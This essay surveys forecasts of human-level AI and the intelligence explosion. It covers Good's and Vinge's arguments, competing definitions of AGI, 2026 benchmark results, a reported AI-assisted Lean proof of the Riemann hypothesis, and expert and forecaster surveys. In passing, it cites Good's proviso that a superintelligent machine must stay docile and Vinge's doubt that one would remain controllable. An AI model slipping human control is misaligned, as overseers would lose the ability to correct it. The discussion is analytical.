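# Will human-level AI arrive soon, and does the singularity deserve serious thought either way?

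## Two questions: when human-level AI comes, and what would follow

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive. They also disagree about whether it would build more capable AI, which would build still more capable AI, quickly leading to superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than any human). This process is called the intelligence explosion or the singularity.

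In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average human, arrived within the next three decades. He put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one-half. He thought some predictions of an earlier arrival relied too much on hardware trends, when the hard part was finding the right algorithms. He also argued that academics should take the singularity seriously, and regretted that they had mostly left it to internet forums, popular books and workshops.

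These views are compatible because they answer three different questions: when human-level AI will arrive, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and whether the matter merits serious thought now. A person can expect human-level AI within five years and still doubt the explosion. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the time between human-level AI and superintelligence as a separate estimate and lists reasons why it might be long. Computing power might run short, or the available training data might make it easier to improve within the human range than beyond it. Chalmers allowed for a long wait for human-level AI, but leaned toward superintelligence following within decades, barring a disaster or a decision to stop.

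Whether to think about all this now also depends on how much is at stake and whether early thought does any good. Chalmers argued that even a small chance of so large an event warrants some attention, which applies even if human-level AI is far off. Two of his critics advised against spending much thought on the subject, but they didn't appeal to dates either. Chalmers reports in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave priority to environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett to our dependence on the internet. The two questions are partly related. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible needs no view on what it would do next, and a date five years off leaves less time to prepare than a date in 2090.

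### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In the passage that Chalmers and most later writers quote, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he wrote, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind and that people would never need to invent anything else.

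Chalmers fills in a step that Good left implicit. Suppose people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine can design a successor more intelligent than anything people could have designed. Since people designed the original machine, the successor must be more intelligent than the original. The same reasoning then applies to the successor, and to each machine after it. The argument depends on each machine keeping a real advantage in design over its maker, which someone could deny. It also doesn't establish how fast this would happen, since it would hold equally well whether each improvement took fifty years or a month.

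Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't affect his argument. Some of his other views seem surprisingly current. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are artificial neural networks. He also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

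The idea had been forming for years before 1965. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writings, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) finds a precursor in lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, but that a machine above that level could build one more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip us. Good used the word "explosion" in 1959.

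*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published five years after Good's best-known paper, proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. Muehlhauser quotes Good's reasoning that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". Good was more optimistic than Chalmers about how soon the machine would come, but both argued that the possibility deserved serious thought even if the chance was small.

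### The word "singularity"

The word "singularity", which Good did not use in the passage that made him famous, came from von Neumann. In 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technological progress accelerating toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the term. In a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its *Singularity* entry, Vinge remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He used it in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983.

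Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He wrote about the future for a living, and he complained that an honest story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which was about ordinary technological progress becoming very fast. Vinge thought the transition would come from technology creating something smarter than a human.

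Superhuman intelligence could come from enhancing people as well as from building computers. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, lists four routes to it, which are intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user could be considered superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge also quoted Good's proviso, which many later quotations leave out, that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted that such a machine would be anyone's tool.

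The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but changed its meaning. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his definition of the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition doesn't mention machines that design better machines. Kurzweil predicted the singularity would come around 2045, a date that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces largely to extrapolated trends in computer hardware.

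People had come to use the word "singularity" for so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, sorted its uses into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He attributed a modest claim and a strong claim to each school.

- *Accelerating change*, Kurzweil's school. The modest claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.
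- *The event horizon*, Vinge's school. Minds better than ours will produce a future different in kind from anything we know. In the strong version that future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Nobody can say where a chess program will move unless they play at its level.
- *The intelligence explosion*, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

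The modest claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but the strong ones conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the long-running regular growth in computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 means predicting events beyond Vinge's horizon. It also assumes that superhuman chip designers would keep to the pace that human designers set, but in an intelligence explosion they would exceed it.

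From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion. Chalmers chose the same sense and distinguished it from a stricter, mathematical one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite within a finite time. That is probably physically impossible, but an intelligence explosion can end far above the human level without reaching infinity.

Whether a claim about the singularity is true depends on which sense of the word is meant. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he told a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). That December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity'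 Is near* (Sanders, 2026), which adds that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. If all three statements describe one event, they contradict each other, because he said it was about to happen after saying it had already begun. They make more sense as loose talk about accelerating change, so they are weak evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

### What a timeline is

Careful forecasters give a timeline for human-level AI, which is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold, rather than the single year that newspapers like to report. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how one survey got such distributions from AI experts. For each of 32 milestones, the researchers asked for the year by which the expert thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it, known as the median date, and then for the years that matched a 10% and a 90% chance.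 They also asked how likely AI was to reach the milestone by 2026 and by 2036.

Two people with very different median dates for human-level AI may still agree about a lot. Here are the timelines of two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, who use the same definition of human-level AI.

| Chance of arrival by | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Ben | 12% | 30% | 50% | 75% |

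Ana's median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI is 2040, and Ben's is 2060. But both think there is more than a 10% chance it will arrive by 2030, so both should support any precaution worth taking at a 10% chance. Both also think there is at least a 15% chance that it will arrive after 2100 or never.

It will take a long time to find out whether Ana or Ben had the better timeline. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, that will be only modest evidence for Ana's, since she gave that outcome about twice the probability that Ben did. If it does not, the evidence for Ben's will be weaker still, since he gave that outcome 88% and she gave it 75%.

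A median can also move without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose 2030 passes with no human-level AI, and Ana learns nothing else in the meantime. She has to drop the 25% she had placed on earlier dates and scale up the rest to total 100%. Her new median is the date by which she had originally given human-level AI a 62.5% chance of arriving. If she had spread her probability evenly between 2040 and 2060, that date is in the early 2050s. Her median is now more than a decade later than it was a few years ago, even though she has applied her original opinion consistently.

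In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was unlikely by 2040 but more likely than not by 2100, so his median estimate fell between those years.

### The technical terms

Disputes about dates now turn on a particular kind of system, and five terms come up constantly.

A *language model* is a neural network, made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system attempts something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An *AI agent* is a system that runs a language model in a loop to work through a task step by step, often with tools such as a web browser. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare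 AI systems.

Training compute turned out to matter more than Chalmers had expected. In 2010 he named software as the biggest bottleneck and said that no one had come close to the right algorithms. In *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (2026), he told the journalist Chris Hayes that the current wave of AI began in 2012, when a neural network beat every earlier system at classifying images. The network's basic design resembled older ones, and "the big difference was computational power," he said.

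How language models learn also bears on whether an intelligence explosion could already be under way. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman's July remark by pointing out that a language model's internal connections stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing from what it does afterwards. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with more data, more chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help with this work by generating training data or writing code, but note that people still start and direct the process.

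The point about fixed connections doesn't rule out Good's explosion, because his machine designs a successor rather than rewiring itself, and a model with fixed connections could do that. The human role is the better objection, and it counts against Altman's claim as long as people do the essential design work. It would no longer count if AI came to do nearly all of that work and people only approved the next training run. Good's explosion could then be under way even though Riemer and Peter could still truthfully say that a human had started the process.

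## What counts as human-level AI, and how close present systems are

Ana and Ben could compare timelines because they defined human-level AI the same way. Real forecasters often define it differently, so two people who seem to disagree about a date may be forecasting different events.

### The main definitions

Chalmers took the average human as his standard, which is a fairly low bar. He judged intelligence by behavior alone, so for his purposes it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious.

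Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues set a much higher bar in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them.

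They also asked about the full automation of labor, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a world with HLMI should have full automation or be close to it. Yet the median date for full automation was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI, as it had been in two earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and can't explain it. One difference between the questions is that respondents had to estimate dates for automating four particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before estimating one for full automation. Whatever the cause, people given a precise definition may still not forecast what it describes.

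*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The institute wrote this definition for LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public.

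The narrowest threshold concerns programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It reserves the term AGI for an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

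| Threshold | Whom the AI must match or beat | Range of work | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (Chalmers) | An average human | Intelligence in general | None |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every task, including physical ones | No human help; cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every occupation | No human help; cheaper than people |
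| AGI for the LEAP panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | A 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale; at most five times the human cost |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | An AI company's whole software staff, in value to the company | Software engineering | None |
| AGI (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | The top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |

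These thresholds can't all be ranked from least to most demanding. HLMI includes surgery and house wiring, which LEAP's AGI leaves out. Yet an AI that a company kept to itself could count as HLMI but not as LEAP's AGI.

The names are a poor guide too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. One, from an older expert survey, is also called high-level machine intelligence, but requires only that machines can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

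### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse. First, an AI with a given capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it. Then people build it into widely used products. Finally, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

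The delay between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release.

HLMI is defined by capability alone, whereas LEAP's AGI also requires a first step of deployment, since the system has to be on sale. Some forecasters use a third threshold, "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A laboratory test could not confirm that AI had reached this threshold. The results that follow are all evidence about capability.

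### Mathematics and physics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with one of the company's unreleased AI models. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

The people who develop Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

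- the library states the hypothesis correctly;
- Alpöge's code compiles;
- the theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in the library;
- several independent checking programs accept the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) at MIT reported compiling all 175,187 modules of the code without an error.

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That is a good answer to the suspicion that AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. The proof was also not an isolated success. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that on October 6 OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known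 open problem. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

The machine had help, though. Häggström credits Alpöge's "judicious and patient prompting", which matters for HLMI because that definition requires unaided machines. The AI's explanation of the proof also runs to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight and understanding, and that this one doesn't. Their complaint gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. If one counts tasks, it applies only to explaining to mathematicians why the hypothesis holds, which is a separate task from settling it.

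*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary research work, with 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring specialty considerably longer. In one, the AI agent must find a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, rework the equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

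The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right with web search, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web search it got 46. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent through the test only once, so a difference of a problem or two could be luck. A more important limit is that the test used what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Before a physicist reaches a calculation like this, someone has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn the question into something calculable. Agents seem much weaker at those earlier steps. When asked to suggest new problems, they focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. When a problem proved too hard, they were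 also poor at finding a simpler one that was just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues concluded that experts still have to set the direction, but they based this on their experience with the agents, and nobody has measured these weaknesses.

### Paid work and simple questions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole paid jobs. It uses 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client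 would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the freelance projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about the model that the company released in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The model that solved 49 of 50 physics problems did acceptable work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

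Mazeika and colleagues also excluded some parts of ordinary jobs from the index, namely physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on much easier material, writing 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, with small variations within each group. They included only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

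The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. Claude Fable 5.2, which did so well on the freelance projects, came ninth with 74%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are random, its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The best models do better than this because their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

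People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each group, without tools, and dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. On the remaining questions, people were right 91% of the time, which is still lower than the best models' scores. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row. If their mistakes also fell at random, they would manage it only about 21% of the time.

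The exam therefore doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people, but it does show that people and models find different things hard. In the larger set from which Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy, were among the models' weakest skills. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

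### Which definitions present systems meet

AI has not reached HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The best model fell short of the professional on well over half of the freelance projects. Labor is not fully automated either, since those projects come from paid occupations. Present systems also don't meet the standard of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

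Present systems almost certainly fall short of LEAP's AGI as well, though the argument is less direct. That definition lets an AI fail at 10% of the tasks in an occupation, and one badly done task can spoil a whole project, so an AI could meet the definition and still fail many freelance projects. But the index compares the AI with whichever freelancer did the job, while LEAP's AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so it should score well above 41%. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least in physics, where a calculation that would take an expert much of a day costs $3.

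The Automated Coder is harder to judge. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues still placed it in the future. Coding models have improved since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. But the definition depends on which loss a company would rather bear, and no benchmark measures that, so a company could cross this threshold without anyone outside noticing.

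Chalmers's threshold is the one most open to dispute. An average person could not do most of the freelance projects, let alone the physics, and does slightly worse than the best models even on questions like the mug-counting one. So one can reasonably argue that AI has already passed the average human. However, Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 scheme that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from that year, scored 57%, and long-term memory was among the serious gaps in current systems. That model is now well out of date, and a well-educated adult is a higher standard than an average one. But an average person remembers last month's work, and someone who considers such memory essential to intelligence can reasonably say that a system without it falls short.

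Some people say that AGI is already here. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that language models qualified because they could handle an enormous range of topics and tasks, however imperfectly. They used "general" to mean broad. The claim is now hard to deny in that sense, but it can be true even if AI does much of the work worse than a professional would.

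VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) claims that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but accepts that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If people still have to do those tasks, the threshold can't be HLMI.

### Whether uneven abilities make "human-level" meaningless

GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the physics problems but completed about 21% of the freelance projects, and one can object that no single level describes such a system. An average would depend on how much weight each ability gets, and no fact would settle which weights are right. AI is far above human level if mathematics gets most of the weight and below it if design work does. Researchers call such a profile "jagged", and Sarma and colleagues allow that AI may stay jagged as it improves. In that case there may never be a time when AI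 is roughly as capable as a person, because its strongest abilities would pass ours years before its weakest ones caught up.

This is a serious problem for a definition like Chalmers's, which compares AI with a person on one scale. HLMI avoids it by covering every task, so the tasks don't need to be weighted against each other. AI reaches HLMI when people no longer do any task better or more cheaply. Uneven progress can delay that date but doesn't make it less well defined.

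The definition has drawbacks. By the time AI's weakest ability reaches the human standard, most of its other abilities will probably be far beyond it, so "human-level" would be an odd description. A single unimportant task that is hard for AI could also delay the date for years. LEAP's 90% rule avoids that problem, but the number is somewhat arbitrary. Much of what people worry about could also happen earlier, since a system might be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology long before it could do everything else.

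Chalmers acknowledged that he was assuming a single measure of intelligence for simplicity, and that someone might deny there is one. He replied that the argument for an intelligence explosion could instead be based on a specific capacity, such as the ability to design AI systems. Good's reasoning would then apply to that capacity alone, even if none of the machines could reliably count everyday objects.

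Dennett similarly objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centered that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that even a human-centered measure captures something we care about, so an explosion in that quantity would still matter enormously.

If Chalmers is right, people who want to know whether an intelligence explosion is near should look mainly at how well AI does AI research. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI, and one uses this criterion, defining AGI as AI that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development.

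The Riemann proof is some evidence here. Yudkowsky, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. This is plausible for parts of AI research with a clear test, such as making a program run faster. It is less plausible for deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, since it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Chandra and colleagues found that agents in physics were weakest at this kind of judgment.

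## What forecasters say, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Most published dates for human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers, panels that include skilled forecasters, or prediction platforms (websites that pool many people's forecasts). The median dates range from 2033 to 2116. Some of this spread comes from forecasters using different thresholds for human-level AI, but the wording of the questions also matters a great deal.

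### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's team ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its respondents publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Each person who answers a timing question gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

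| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the averaged curve reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation.

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. Their forecasts for concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine-learning paper, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. So the new HLMI date may reflect a change in the general mood more than a reassessment of what AI could do.

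An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave similar dates, with a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom collected the answers in 2012 and 2013, using a less demanding definition than Grace's team. In these surveys the expected date has stayed between 2040 and 2061 for a decade and the wait has become shorter, contrary to the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

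Grace's team also asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave it about an even chance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reported that half of the respondents in 2016 called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent in 2023 also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Like Chalmers, the typical researcher therefore expects something like superintelligence to follow HLMI, but over decades.

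AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The usual complaint about these surveys is that few people answer them. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% of those invited in 2023 responded, and suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk had ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most of the groups of researchers they could identify responded at similar rates. But this doesn't rule out that, within each group, people who take advanced AI seriously were more willing to respond.

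### How the question changes the answer

A bigger problem is that researchers give inconsistent answers, as the 69-year gap between their dates for HLMI and full automation suggests. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Only the HLMI questions asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimate when machines could do it. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give a later date for full automation. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people continuing to work as, say, priests even with better machines available. The instructions were to ignore jobs in which being human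 is itself an advantage, but respondents may not have done so.

The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Grace's team asked half the respondents in how many years HLMI would reach a given probability, such as 50%, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, such as 20. Logically, both sets of answers describe the same curve, but respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

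*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the conflict in the raw answers. People asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20, while people asked how likely it was to exist within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%. Grace's team assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference comes from the question and not from who answered it.

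It isn't obvious which form is better. People asked when the chance will reach 90% have no good way to say they think it never will. Some respondents wrote enormous numbers instead, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years. But people who see "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" in the question may take these as a hint about the sensible range.

Grace and colleagues got 2047 by averaging the two forms. For a third estimate, they asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human level during their time in it, and extended that rate of progress forward. The median result was human-level performance in that area after 19 years.

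Adamczewski argues for also pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, since they concern roughly the same event and journalists have mostly reported the earlier date. He also replaces the average of the curves with their median. With both changes, the same 2023 answers give a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very little that the median is better than the mean, so there is no strong reason to treat 2073 as the field's true opinion. His finding that individual researchers differ widely is more useful. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

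Changes between surveys are better evidence than the dates themselves, because the questions were worded nearly the same way each time. Forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 by too much to be chance. Even the question form that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined result for 2022.

### The LEAP panel

The best recent figures come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which answered questions about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

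The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that included, the chance of agreement reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. News reports are likely to shorten the forecast to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is slightly wrong.

The institute also asked when a majority of panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. This was practical, because somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and nobody will test the thousands of tasks in the definition one by one. But forecasters then have to predict both when the technology will exist and how long a majority will take to accept it. People still argue about whether AI has passed the level of an average human, and a panel could argue for years about whether it has reached the level of a 90th-percentile professional. The panel could also agree too early. If panelists expect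 their colleagues to be slow, their dates for agreement will be later than their dates for AGI, and we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

The institute misreported the answers to an earlier LEAP question of this kind. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. A reader pointed out in the comments that experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. That share is not a probability, since someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question from 2026 is better in this respect because it asks for a probability, though it is the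 probability of a vote.

LEAP panelists have also come to expect a larger impact from AI. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Among superforecasters who answered both times, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity. But the average change was small, and 74% of everyone who answered twice gave a second rating within one point of their first.

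### Prediction platforms and recent revisions

Forecasters on Metaculus, the best-known prediction platform for this question, expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours reports that as of February 2026 their combined forecast, with nearly 2,000 contributors, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median estimate was about 50 years away. The estimate has since moved much closer, though it moved two years later over the year to February 2026.

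The Metaculus definition has four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers that condition too strict, but finds the definition too lenient in other ways because it doesn't require the AI to work on long projects or have new scientific insights. An AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's definition is much stricter about such jobs, so a LEAP forecast well after 2033 is compatible with a Metaculus forecast of 2033.

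Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast AGI are probably unusually interested in AI. By comparison, 33 superforecasters who answered a question with the same definition in 2022 gave a median estimate of a 25% chance by 2048. Samotsvety, a separate team of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, considered the same definition in 2023 and gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Their higher estimate may reflect greater knowledge of AI, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to study it, so the difference doesn't show which group was right.

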